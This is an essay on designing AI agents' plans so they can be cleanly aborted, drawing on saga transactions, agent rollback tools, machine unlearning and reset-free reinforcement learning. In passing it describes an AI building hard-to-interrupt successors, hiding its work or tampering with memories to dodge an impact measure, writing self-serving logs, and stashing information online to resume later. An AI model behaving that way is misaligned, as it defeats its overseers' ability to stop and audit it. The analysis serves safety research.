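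### Successors

A critic of Alex Turner's impact measure raised a related objection, that an agent might build a successor to carry out the plan and then do nothing itself. Because Turner's measure scores one step at a time, an agent whose job is to drive someone around could build a self-driving car that needs only one button press, press the button, and then stay idle. The critic added that people might find the successor harder to interrupt than the original agent.

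An order to abort then goes to an agent that is already idle. Under the further reading, with future inaction as the baseline, that agent passes with a score of zero while its successor carries on. The net reading does better because it counts the car and everything the car does. But counting the successor's effects doesn't stop the successor, and an AI that built one without an off-switch has no abort subplan left to run. The definition has to require that the abort reaches every agent the plan created.

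It is unclear what counts as an agent here. A thermostat that the AI installed might count as one, because it adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal, but switching it off in January could freeze the pipes. The AI may also have hired a decorator, who is certainly an agent but can't be switched off. The AI can tell the decorator that the job is cancelled, pay for the work already done, and perhaps pay something for the work the decorator turned down to take the job.

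### Undoing a step that other people have already acted on

Database researchers have studied this situation since the 1980s. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. In the usual design, other users can't see the changes until the transaction is complete, so cancelling it doesn't affect them. This works for a transaction that lasts a fraction of a second, but one that runs for hours keeps other users waiting.

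Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, with other people's transactions free to run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or *compensating transactions* make amends for the part that ran. If someone cancels after step $k$, the usual order is

$$T_1,\, T_2,\, \dots,\, T_k,\, C_k,\, \dots,\, C_2,\, C_1,$$

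where $C_i$ compensates for $T_i$. This is very close to an abortable plan, down to the requirement that someone writes the compensations in advance. It also shares the weakness of one, because other people may have acted on step 1 before $C_1$ runs.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, worked out when those people end up where they would have been anyway. Let $T$ be the cancelled transaction, $C$ its compensation, and $D$ the transactions that read something $T$ wrote. Let $X(S)$ be the result of running all of them from a starting state $S$, and $Y(S)$ the result of some run of $D$ alone from the same state. The compensation is *sound* if

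$$X(S) = Y(S).$$

In the vocabulary of aborted plans, this is the net reading with an initial inaction baseline and a limit of zero.

They prove that compensation is sound if every operation in $C$ commutes with every operation in $D$, meaning their order makes no difference. If $T$ adds 2 to a number, somebody else adds 5, and $C$ subtracts 2, the result is the same as if $T$ had never run. If nobody has read what $T$ wrote, $C$ is an ordinary undo.

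Their airline example shows how this fails. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken, and the airline has turned away ten requests. $T$ books the last five seats. Someone then asks for three seats and the airline refuses. Later, $C$ cancels $T$'s booking.

| | Seats taken | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| After the booking, the refusal and the cancellation | 95 | 11 |
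| If $T$ had never run | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation restored every seat that $T$ took, but three people still aren't on the flight. The paper calls this outcome unsound but intuitively acceptable. That may be right for an airline's records, but the three travellers might not find it acceptable, and the effect on them should count as part of what the aborted plan leaves behind. If there had been plenty of seats, the booking and the cancellation would have commuted and the compensation would have been sound. An AI should therefore avoid taking the last of any resource if its plans need to stay abortable.

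Korth and colleagues also define weaker kinds of soundness, in which the final state only has to be related in some chosen way to what it would have been without $T$. For example, any rule that the database would satisfy without $T$ should still hold after the compensation. For an aborted plan, the relation could be "differs by no more than the limit", which would make "low" part of the formal definition. But some of their guarantees require the dependent transactions to follow a fixed sequence of operations whatever they read, and people who read an email don't follow a fixed sequence. The paper also excludes what it calls real actions, such as dispensing money or firing a missile. According to the later survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, there is still no accepted standard theory of compensation.

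### Why a refund is not the same as no purchase

Even a compensating action as simple as returning a purchase can leave other effects of the sale in place. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. By then, the sale may have led the shop to order more stock and add the customer to its mailing list. The shop needs a policy on whether to cancel the order, whether to take the customer off the list, and whether to give cash or store credit.

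Suppose the painting AI buys all 40 tins of pink paint in town on Monday for £1,200. On Tuesday a theatre that needs three tins finds none and pays £90 extra to get them elsewhere, and the shop orders 40 more. On Wednesday the owner calls off the job, the AI returns the paint and the shop refunds the £1,200. The owner's bank balance is what it would have been without the purchase, but the shop has 80 tins instead of 37 and the theatre is £90 poorer. If the deviation measure counts only the owner's money, the residue is zero.

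The AI could pay the theatre £90 of the owner's money. That moves the loss from the theatre to the owner, and the theatre still doesn't get Tuesday afternoon back. So a compensating action shouldn't erase a difference from the residue the way restoring the earlier state does. It should at most reduce the weight of a loss, and only if whoever suffered the loss accepts the payment. Otherwise a rich owner's AI could do almost any damage and stay within the limit by paying for it.

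Promises are even harder to account for, because breaking one is also a change. If the decorator turned down a £400 job because the AI had promised them work, cancelling may do more harm than letting them finish. But if an AI could continue a plan to keep its promises, it could protect any plan from being aborted by signing contracts with heavy cancellation penalties. The harm and expense of breaking a promise should count against the plan when the AI makes the promise, before anyone orders an abort.

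Some researchers want AI agents to have commitment devices, such as contracts that software enforces automatically. These devices are useful because they are hard to back out of, but that also makes a plan difficult to abort. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses how they could help agents cooperate, and warns that an agent might misunderstand its user and commit money to a project the user doesn't support.

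### Undo for language-model agents

Chan and colleagues also propose *rollbacks*, tools for voiding or undoing what an agent has done. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues want similar tools wherever agents work, so that a user could reverse a mistaken payment, or the administrators of a messaging system could take down a harmful text that spreads from agent to agent.

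Several systems from 2025 and 2026 build undo into the agent's own tools. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool has three parts. The first saves whatever the tool would need to reverse its action. For example, it copies a database before the tool deletes it, because the deletion would also destroy the information needed to rebuild it. The second part performs the action. The third is a script that can restore the earlier state until the agent's session commits, when the system deletes the saved copy. External mail and payments can't be reversed this way, so the system marks those tools as unrecoverable and holds their calls until the agents ahead in the queue have committed.

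Other systems borrow directly from sagas. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it sets up a workflow, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing systems, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a severity score gets worse. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, a blog post by miclchen, adds that STRATUS refuses destructive actions it couldn't recover from, and that its developers report significantly better results than agents without this mechanism on tests of repairing cloud failures. But those tests measure repair, and a cloud system can work properly while a forgotten password is still valid, which the severity score may not reflect.

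Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service an agent calls should return a note on how to undo the call and by when. If one service calls others, it passes on the earliest of their deadlines. People could use the same rule to work out how long they have to abort a plan cleanly. miclchen notes that Gmail lets people take back a message for 30 seconds, while Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. A plan that sends a message and deletes an event could therefore be fully undone only within 30 seconds of sending the message.

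The blog post proposes avoiding the deadline by delaying the action, though nobody has tested this. Emails would stay as drafts and messages would wait in a queue until a person approved them in batches. An abort would then mostly mean discarding the queue. This relies on the result from the database theory that undoing is simple as long as nobody has read anything. The post estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions would take a person two to five minutes. It also warns that the agent may get confused and, for instance, send a follow-up to an email still waiting for approval.

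Some rollback systems are designed to help an agent try again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) and *AgentRewind* (2026) return the agent to an earlier state but let it keep what it learned from the failed attempt. Keeping that lesson helps an agent that still has a task to finish, but after an abort it makes the plan easier to resume.

### How well undo works

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports the most detailed tests and sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes.

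| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state, if no outsider has seen the change | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and passwords | 39 |
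| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class. The authors drafted these ratings with AI assistance. One of them reviewed 148 tools, again with an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the draft on 75, chose a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for six. The share is therefore uncertain, but the review gives no reason to think that the drafts exaggerate the problem. The definition of "compensable" also has a gap, because the person or agent whose authority is in question decides what counts as acceptable. In the paint example, that would be the owner and not the theatre.

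Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo directly on small artificial examples. An agent edited a file, and then someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both had edited the same line, the merging method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

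In another test, the agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent undid its work by deleting the table. The other person's row was lost, but the database looked exactly as it had before the plan, so judged against that earlier state the abort was perfect. When the test used a slightly different table and nobody added a row, the deletion left behind an empty internal table that the database had created for itself, which is a real but surely negligible residue.

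The worst result came from Git, a system that programmers use to record versions of their files. The agent recorded a version, a colleague recorded another on top of it, and the standard undo command then removed the colleague's version and left the agent's in place. A simple check prevented this by refusing to undo unless the latest version was still the agent's own. In an abort subplan, too, "undo the last change" is only right if nobody has changed anything since the agent did.

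These tests used cases selected because they were likely to cause trouble, so they don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. People's changes in the tests also came one after another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents act at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with all the others.

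### What undo can't reach

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an agent's own memory is easy to roll back because one can cut off the end of its record. Changes to the world are only partly reversible, and the time and computing power the agent used cannot be recovered. *Parallax* (2026) saves the earlier state before any destructive action, but does not guarantee that it can undo sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions. Chan and colleagues add physical harm by robots to these cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability it covered, and that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. The survey explains that rollback is difficult to add later because a system can only undo the consequences of a bad record if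 it noted which actions relied on that record when it took them.

An operator cannot remove copies from other people's computers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that a software package published by an Anthropic model during a test ran on 15 outside systems before the public registry removed it. Deleting the original does not remove copies that people have already installed, so an abort subplan can only notify the people who have them.

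Even where undo is possible, somebody has to agree to provide it. Chan and colleagues expect some resistance. Online merchants, for example, can't predict demand if agents' orders might be reversed at any time. They also worry about moral hazard. If undo is easily available, developers may put less effort into preventing mistakes and users may watch their agents less closely, while whoever runs the undo system bears the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest that users might pay for access through insurance premiums or by covering part of each loss.

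An AI planning for an abort could make a similar mistake by assuming an undo will work. Suppose a step would leave a residue of 1,000 if nobody reversed it, and the undo works 98% of the time. The expected residue is $0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$. If the limit is 10, the AI shouldn't take the step.

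## Accounting for information that remains

Suppose the AI designed the paint machines itself. On the day of the abort there are 1,000 machines and 20 copies of the design, some on the workshop computer, some in backups and some in messages to suppliers. Destroying 95% of the machines leaves 50, but deleting 95% of the copies leaves one, and whoever finds it has the whole design and can easily copy it again. Even if the AI has an independent 95% chance of deleting each copy, its chance of deleting all 20 is only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

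Nobody can be sure there were only 20 copies, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a supplier saved a copy the AI doesn't know about, and that a search would find such a copy half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 18%.

Deleting a file is therefore weak evidence that the information in it is gone. It is better to treat information like any other dormant leftover and count what the plan has enabled someone to do with it. A design that anyone could already download would then add no impact. Cancelling a leaked password makes every copy useless, but there is no similar way to make a leaked design harmless.

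### What a plan leaves people and machines knowing

Anyone who has a design or result from the AI saves the time the AI spent producing it. Even if every copy of a design is deleted, people will still know that the machine can be built, which may be enough to make somebody try. But the owner won't want every result deleted. If the AI noticed while preparing the car that the brake pipes were rusting through, the owner would want to keep that finding whether or not the car gets painted.

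Data that the AI has disclosed is harder to deal with. Suppose it sent the owner's bank statement to three suppliers to open accounts with them. An abort subplan can include asking the suppliers to delete the statement, but it can't make people forget what they have read. As with a promise, the loss should be counted when the AI sends the statement. If a plan has to stay abortable, the AI should send as little data as possible and send it as late as possible.

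The agent also keeps information in memory files, in notes and in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns that an agent might store something on the internet and retrieve it in a later session, while its user wrongly assumes that each session starts from a blank slate. An abort that clears only the official memory file would leave that information in place.

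Finally, a plan changes what people believe. In an example from the same white paper, someone switches off an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has invited two of them. The proposed remedy is a script, launched in advance, that tells those two that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. This adds to what they know, but without it they would keep an afternoon free for a meeting nobody is arranging. So the measure should count the false beliefs a plan leaves behind, and correcting one should lower the residue.

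### Allowed consequences

Suppose twelve neighbours saw the half-pink car. They wouldn't have seen it if the plan had never begun, so a measure that counts all new knowledge as residue gives the AI a reason to hide the job. It could work at night, or tell the neighbours that a film crew had borrowed the car. A more capable AI might interfere with their memories. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle.

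The choice of baseline can remove a little of this difference. If the baseline is a world in which the owner withdrew the order just before the first step, the owner remembers giving and withdrawing an order in both worlds, but the neighbours' memories still differ.

Armstrong and Levinstein ran into the same difficulty. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had acted, and this could affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. No weight on the impact penalty would then work, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact. As one precaution, they suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active. This helps little with an aborted plan, because people have to know about a plan to call it off.

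Arbital's entry tries to separate acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones without relying on what people value. The first rule it considers, exempting everything that follows from the completed task, is too broad. If the task is to paint cars pink, the rule exempts people noticing the color, but it also exempts the spread of self-replicating machines if the paint is made of them. Exempting only the consequences that people don't mind would again depend on what they value.

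The entry next considers all the ways of doing the task. Most ways of painting a car pink end with people seeing a pink car, and few end with machines eating the bystanders. Let $q(c)$ be the share of ways of completing the task that lead to consequence $c$. A rule could exempt $c$ whenever $q(c)$ is above, say, 90%, without referring to whether $c$ is good or bad.

However, $q$ depends on how one counts methods. If 95 methods use brushes and sprays and five use self-copying machines, $q$ for the spread of the machines is 5%, so the spread isn't exempt. If each of a million possible machine designs counts as a separate method, $q$ is 99.99% and the spread is exempt. Arbital's entry leaves open the question of whether anyone can define the share rigorously.

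A typical consequence can also be a bad one. If most painters rinse their brushes into the drain, the rule exempts solvent in the drain. Arbital's example is an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant. People would want the AI to prevent a release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown released some.

The entry lists test cases that a finished measure would have to classify correctly. A fall in hospitals' income after a cure for cancer should count as low impact, and the radioactivity should count as high impact. According to the entry, this would be hard, though perhaps not impossible, to achieve with a measure that has no values in it. If no such measure exists, people could list the acceptable consequences by hand, which may be manageable because a limited task has few of them.

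The list of allowed effects is even shorter after an abort, because nobody is waiting for the benefits of a pink car. It mainly has to allow people to know that the plan was begun and called off, and what it did. This covers the neighbours' gossip but not the contents of the bank statement, though those are equally true. Making that distinction requires a judgement about privacy, so the list still depends on values, but it is far easier to write than a full account of what people care about.

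### Keeping records while removing traces

Yudkowsky wanted an aborted AI to keep log files, but these are traces too, so an impact measure that counts them rewards the AI for deleting them. The simplest answer is to exempt records for overseers, the people responsible for checking the AI.

There is a precedent in the work of Armstrong and Levinstein, who exempt an AI's message $O$ so that it can say something useful. They compare two worlds that both contain the message:

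$$R = \max_w \bigl\lvert P(V_w\mid X,O) - P(V_w\mid \neg X,O)\bigr\rvert.$$

As before, $X$ is the event that the AI is turned on, and $V_w$ is the list of measured quantities in world $w$. The comparison only makes sense if the same message is possible when the AI is off, so the paper adds another system that sends random messages. It warns that the exemption blocks other routes of influence but does not make the message itself safe.

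If a log replaces the message, the log is false in the world without the plan, and an overseer who reads it and checks the car finds no pink paint. It is simpler not to count the log, or what people do after reading it, as impact. People's reactions have to be exempt because otherwise the AI would have a reason to write a log so dull that nobody acts on it.

This rule has several weaknesses:

- The AI no longer gains by deleting the log, but it doesn't lose anything either. Keeping the log therefore has to be a condition of a successful abort.
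- The AI could copy the machine design into the log, where it would survive the clean-up. The log can instead hold a fingerprint of the file, a short code that lets people recognize a copy but not rebuild the design. If overseers need the design itself to hunt for surviving machines, they can keep it under lock, and it should count as a leftover.
- An AI that wants to resume the plan could write a log that makes the abort look foolish. Shavit and colleagues expect an agent that has to justify itself afterwards to produce made-up reasoning, and they want users to have a ledger of its actions. Software outside the agent's control could write that ledger as the actions happen.
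- The log may contain private data. Shavit and colleagues warn that keeping sensitive data from an agent's sessions creates privacy risks, and that monitoring can push users to censor themselves. It is enough for the log to show that the AI sent a bank statement to three suppliers at 10:04, without reproducing the statement.
- If the agent can read the log later, the log works as a set of notes for starting again.

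Records for overseers are exempt from counting as residue only if people fixed their format before the plan began, separate software wrote them, and the agent can't read them after the abort. Anything else the AI writes down counts as residue, even if it is labelled a log. The exempt records also need a deletion date, late enough for people to have finished checking the abort.

### Machine unlearning

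Researchers have already defined "as if it had never been seen" for data that influenced a trained model. Machine unlearning means removing that influence, and the standard is a model retrained from scratch without the data. For an AI that learned from the owner's files during the paint job, that retrained model is the initial inaction baseline for its weights. People can build and inspect this baseline if they can afford the training, which they can't do with the world in which the car was never touched.

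Let $D$ be all the training data, $S$ the part to forget, $\mathcal A$ the training procedure and $\mathcal U$ the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, so each procedure produces a range of possible models. In the definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work, unlearning succeeds if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

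$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal U(\mathcal A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0, nobody can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The number $\delta$ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. To see what $\varepsilon$ means, set $\delta$ to 0 and imagine an inspector who thinks it equally likely that a model has unlearned the data or never saw it. After the most thorough inspection possible, the inspector can be at most 52.5% sure of either if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but 73% sure if it is 1, and 99.3% sure if it is 5.

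The definition compares what an inspector could infer, not how far apart the weights are. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows why. Each piece of training data affects one weight of a simple model, and that weight is exactly zero if the model never saw the data. Shrinking the weight from 5 to 0.001 brings the model very close to one retrained without the data, but the removal can still fail completely, because an inspector can tell from the 0.001 that the data was used.

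One removal method for linear models corrects the weights and relies on random noise to hide whatever the correction misses. Developers have to add the noise during the original training, before anyone requests a removal. The maximum error left by the correction grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a model that will go through a hundred aborted jobs needs far more noise than one that will go through a single job.

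An AI can still know how to do the job after a successful removal. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that the definition requires removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on $S$. If a model learned about circles from many examples, it will still recognize circles after forgetting two of them. The researchers call this kind of removal *untraining* and want to reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour.

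Untraining is the right standard for most aborts, since it leaves the AI with the knowledge it would have had without the plan. Removing everything it knows about self-copying machines would also erase what it knew before the plan, which would be a further change. But people who cancelled the job because the machines frightened them may want all of that knowledge removed, and they would have to order it separately.

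### How well approximate unlearning works

Retraining a large model for every cancelled job would be too expensive, so most methods adjust the existing model. According to *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025), these approximate methods often can't control precisely how completely they remove a given example. Developers usually check the result by looking at the model's outputs, but two 2026 studies suggest this isn't enough.

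*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) tested seven methods of making image classifiers forget one class of picture, comparing the results with ten models retrained without that class. One method, SSD, looked nearly perfect judging by its outputs, with 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 97% on the rest. But its internal representations of the forgotten pictures had a similarity of 0.60 to those of the retrained models, while nearly all pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84. Six of the seven methods fell outside the retrained models' normal range on all six internal measures, and the seventh did on four. Another retrained model, held back as a control, fell within the range on five measures and gave an unclear result on the sixth.

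Some methods also seem to go too far in making a model forget. A standard test for whether a model had trained on the forgotten pictures gave 26% for the control and only 4% to 5% for two of the methods. If the aim is to match a model that never saw the data, a figure far below the control's is also a trace, although the field usually treats lower figures as better.

The differences had practical effects. The researchers showed the models five of the forgotten pictures again and counted the rounds of training they needed to recognize the class. Seven of the ten retrained models succeeded, in 44 to 48 rounds. SSD took 25 to 35, and another method, POUR-D, took 15 or 16 in the two runs out of three that succeeded. As with the box of switched-off machines, the worry for an aborted plan is that what remains makes it quicker to resume. However, an internal difference doesn't always mean that the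 information is easy to get back. Amnesiac, another method, never recovered the class within the time allowed, although its internal representations were among the furthest from those of the retrained models.

The second study, *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026), is weaker evidence. It tested four methods, mainly on small networks trained on tables of data such as medical and credit records. On average, all four passed the usual output checks, but the internal traces were statistically significant in 10 of 12 conditions. The traces were small, and the result depends on how the forgotten records are compared with the retained ones. The main measure uses the median retained record. In a simpler test, using the mean instead reduced the number of significant conditions from 12 to 3.

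Neither study tested large language models on this question. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in four different orders, and then had each model unlearn the same dataset. The results depended on the order. Unlearning's effect on mathematics test scores, for example, varied by more than 20 percentage points. A method that uses only the data to be forgotten has no information about the order, so it can't be relied on to match a retrained model. For a simple linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between models trained in two different orders eventually grows exponentially as unlearning continues. Their argument doesn't cover methods that also use the retained data, or that prepare for unlearning during training.

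They also found that models were usually slowest to unlearn whatever they had learned last. In the smallest Llama model, the basic method reduced the log probability of the unwanted answers by 5.3 to 7.9 when other training had followed, but by only 0.2 when the model had just learned them. This is a problem for aborting a plan, because what an AI learned during the plan is often the last thing it learned.

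An easier solution is to save a copy of the weights before the plan begins and restore it after an abort. If the AI learned nothing else during the plan, the saved copy is exactly the model that would have existed without the plan. If it was also learning from other jobs, restoring the copy erases what it learned from them too. An even safer option is to store what the AI learns in a separate memory file for each job instead of in the weights. People can then remove what it learned from the aborted plan by deleting one file, without affecting the others, provided the AI hasn't copied the contents elsewhere.

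## Writing the criterion and planning so that it can be met

People can restore an AI's weights after an abort only if someone saved a copy before the plan began. Most abort subplans also depend on earlier choices. For example, an AI can cancel a hotel room at no charge only if it chose a rate with free cancellation instead of the cheapest rate. A criterion for abortable plans therefore has to apply at every moment during the plan when an abort order could come.

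### The criterion

Take a plan of $n$ steps, and suppose the order to abort comes when the agent has finished $t$ of them. Let $c$ be an abort subplan with $|c|$ actions. Let $s_t^{c}(H)$ be the state of the world $H$ hours after the order if the agent carries out $c$, let $b_t(H)$ be the baseline at the same moment, and let $d$ be the deviation measure. The plan is abortable if, for every $t$ from 0 to $n$, there is some $c$ such that

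$$|c| \le k \quad\text{and}\quad d\bigl(s_t^{c}(H);\, b_t(H)\bigr) \le \varepsilon .$$

Whenever the order comes, the AI must be able to bring the residue within the limit $\varepsilon$ by the horizon, using at most $k$ further actions.

The baseline has to be initial inaction or something close to it. Measured against future inaction, stopping immediately always has zero impact, so every plan would pass. The further reading therefore can't serve as the criterion by itself, but it can still supply the separate, stricter limit on damage done by the clean-up.

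The formula needs two amendments before anyone could use it. Cancellations sometimes fail, so the residue should stay within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that people will accept. A suitable subplan may also exist without the AI having identified it, so before each step the AI should have ready the subplan for the situation after that step, in a form that somebody else could carry out if the AI were off.

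| Quantity | Who should set it | If it is too strict | If it is too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the residue, $\varepsilon$ | Whoever gives the order, for their own losses; developers or the law, for losses to others | The AI turns down ordinary jobs or keeps asking for permission | An abort can leave serious damage and still pass |
| Number of actions, $k$ | Developers, from evidence of how reliably the AI cleans up | Harmless plans fail because they have several loose ends | An AI that people have just told to stop can go on acting for hours |
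| Horizon, $H$ | Someone who knows how long each process lasts | A very long horizon brings in events the plan barely influenced | A short one misses slow damage |
| Chance of failure, $\delta$ | Whoever would bear the loss | Almost nothing passes, since no cancellation is certain | The abort often fails when people need it |

The limit on further impact needs at least two parts, one for losses to the user and one for losses to other people, because the owner of a car can decide to risk £500 of their own money but not £500 of a neighbour's. The right value of $k$, the number of actions the AI may take after an order to abort, depends on why people usually give that order. If most orders come from people who have changed their minds, a long clean-up is fine. If many come from people who have just seen the AI do something alarming, $k$ should be small, and the AI should choose plans that it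 can wind up in one or two actions.

### A trip in three bookings

Suppose an AI arranging a trip books a hotel with free cancellation, then a flight with a $40 cancellation fee, then non-refundable concert tickets for $300. The deviation measure is the money the owner loses, and the limit is $100. If the owner calls off the trip, the loss depends on how far the AI has got and on the order of the bookings.

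| Order of bookings | Residue after one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, flight, tickets | $0 | $40 | $340 |
| Hotel, tickets, flight | $0 | $300 | $340 |
| Tickets, hotel, flight | $300 | $300 | $340 |

Buying the tickets is a *point of no return*, a step after which no permitted subplan can bring the residue within the limit. The limit determines which steps, if any, are points of no return. With a limit of $400, this trip has none, and with a limit of $30, booking the flight is already one.

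No order of bookings makes the whole plan abortable, because the residue always ends at $340. But if the AI makes one booking a day from Monday, buying the tickets last lets the owner call off the trip within the limit until Wednesday, while buying them first removes that choice on Monday. So the AI should buy the tickets last, and it should ask before buying them because they will still break the limit.

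The number of actions matters too. After the second booking in the first row, the AI has to cancel both the hotel and the flight. If $k$ is 1, the plan fails at that point, although both cancellations are easy.

A plan can also pass a point of no return while the AI does nothing. Suppose a hotel room costs $250 and free cancellation ends at six on Friday evening. If the AI books the room and the flight, then waits for permission to buy the tickets, the residue is $40 on Friday afternoon and $290 that night. The criterion therefore has to hold at every moment, not only after each step. While waiting for an answer, the AI should track any deadlines after which aborting would leave a larger residue, and ask again or cancel before they pass.

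When the owner approves a purchase, the limit should rise by the amount approved. Approving the tickets would raise it from $100 to $400, so the AI could buy them but could not switch to a cheaper, non-refundable $500 flight. If the limit stayed at $100, every later step would fail whatever the AI did, so the limit would give it no reason to keep the flight cancellable. If approval removed the limit altogether, the AI could switch to the non-refundable flight, and the owner could lose $800.

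The chance of failure needs its own limit because averages can hide large losses. Suppose cancelling the flight fails 5% of the time and the owner then loses the full fare of $500. The average residue after the second booking is

$$0.95 \times 40 + 0.05 \times 500 = 63 \text{ dollars},$$

which is under the limit, but one owner in twenty loses $500. With $\delta$ at 1%, the flight fails the criterion. With $\delta$ at 10%, it passes.

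In a more extreme example from Shavit and colleagues, a user tells an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The paper recommends that people approve decisions that are too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible payment. It adds that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those they approve beforehand. By that rule, the AI could report the hotel booking later but would have to ask before buying the tickets. The paper also warns that people who have to approve many decisions quickly can't consider each one properly. If the AI asked about every $5 bus fare, its owner would be less likely to notice the question about the $300 tickets.

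### Learning to undo

The trip is easy to plan because hotels and airlines publish their terms. A robot that pushes objects around a table has no such list and has to learn which of its actions it can undo. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do this. A robot learns by attempting a task many times, and after each attempt somebody usually has to put everything back. *Leave no Trace* calls this a hard reset and aims to make it rare.

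Their agent learns two policies together, a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that returns to the starting state. The procedure is as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action $a$ in state $s$.
2. Before the agent takes the action, the reset policy estimates how well it could get back afterwards. This estimate is $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. The paper calls this an early abort.
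4. Otherwise the agent takes the action and carries on. At the end of the attempt, the reset policy returns it to the start.
5. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person does a hard reset.

When a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed, and the threshold corresponds to $1-\delta$. The experiments also had something like $\varepsilon$, because a reset didn't have to be perfect. In the main simulated tasks, the agent scored up to 1 for being close to the starting conditions, and a score above 0.7 counted as success.

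In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without making the task take longer to learn. In another, two goals gave the same reward, but one was a trap the agent couldn't leave, and the reset policy kept it out. A good planner should likewise choose a refundable room over a non-refundable one that costs the same.

A simulated robot that pushed a puck to a target learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, but it ended with the same reward and needed half as many hard resets. A robot learning to run along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and ended with a higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this robot learned better because it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

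Too much caution stopped some agents from learning at all. Each agent kept several estimates of its chance of getting back and aborted when they fell below a threshold. In the gridworld, agents that used the average or lowest estimate failed the task when the threshold was high. Only agents that waited for every estimate to fall below the threshold explored efficiently. In the more complex simulations, the choice of rule made little difference.

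These results are encouraging, but they make the method look somewhat better than it is because the medians cover only runs that solved the task, though in most experiments every run did. Two other limits matter more for abortable plans. The method counts all hard resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass is no worse than pushing a block off the table. And the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. This is acceptable in a simulation, but an AI shouldn't have to send a confidential file to a stranger to learn that it can't get the file back.

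Later work has asked people for some of this information. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains an agent to avoid irreversible states and to request help when it needs it. People label which states are irreversible, and a binary search keeps the number of labels small. For example, if a run of 1,000 steps contains one point of no return, a person can find it in about ten answers by saying whether the robot could still have recovered at step 500, then at step 250 or 750, and so on. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) studies when an agent should switch from the task to the reset, which it describes as a neglected part of these methods.

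In all this work, the agent or its training schedule determines when the agent goes back. Nobody tested what happens when a person interrupts at an arbitrary moment. An agent trained this way should still have a usable reset policy whenever it is interrupted, if its estimates are right.

### Preparing the fallback in advance

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed as a general principle that AI agents that send messages and make bookings should always prepare a fallback procedure in case somebody turns them off. The script that warns the two people already invited to the five-person meeting is one such fallback. Because the script runs without the agent, it also works if the agent crashes or loses its internet connection.

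In this example, the fallback has to change with every step. A script the agent wrote after the first invitation doesn't mention the second person, so the agent should update the script before sending each invitation. If it sends the invitation first and crashes before the update, the second person may keep the afternoon free for nothing. If it updates the script first and then crashes, someone may get a message about a meeting they have never heard of, which does much less harm.

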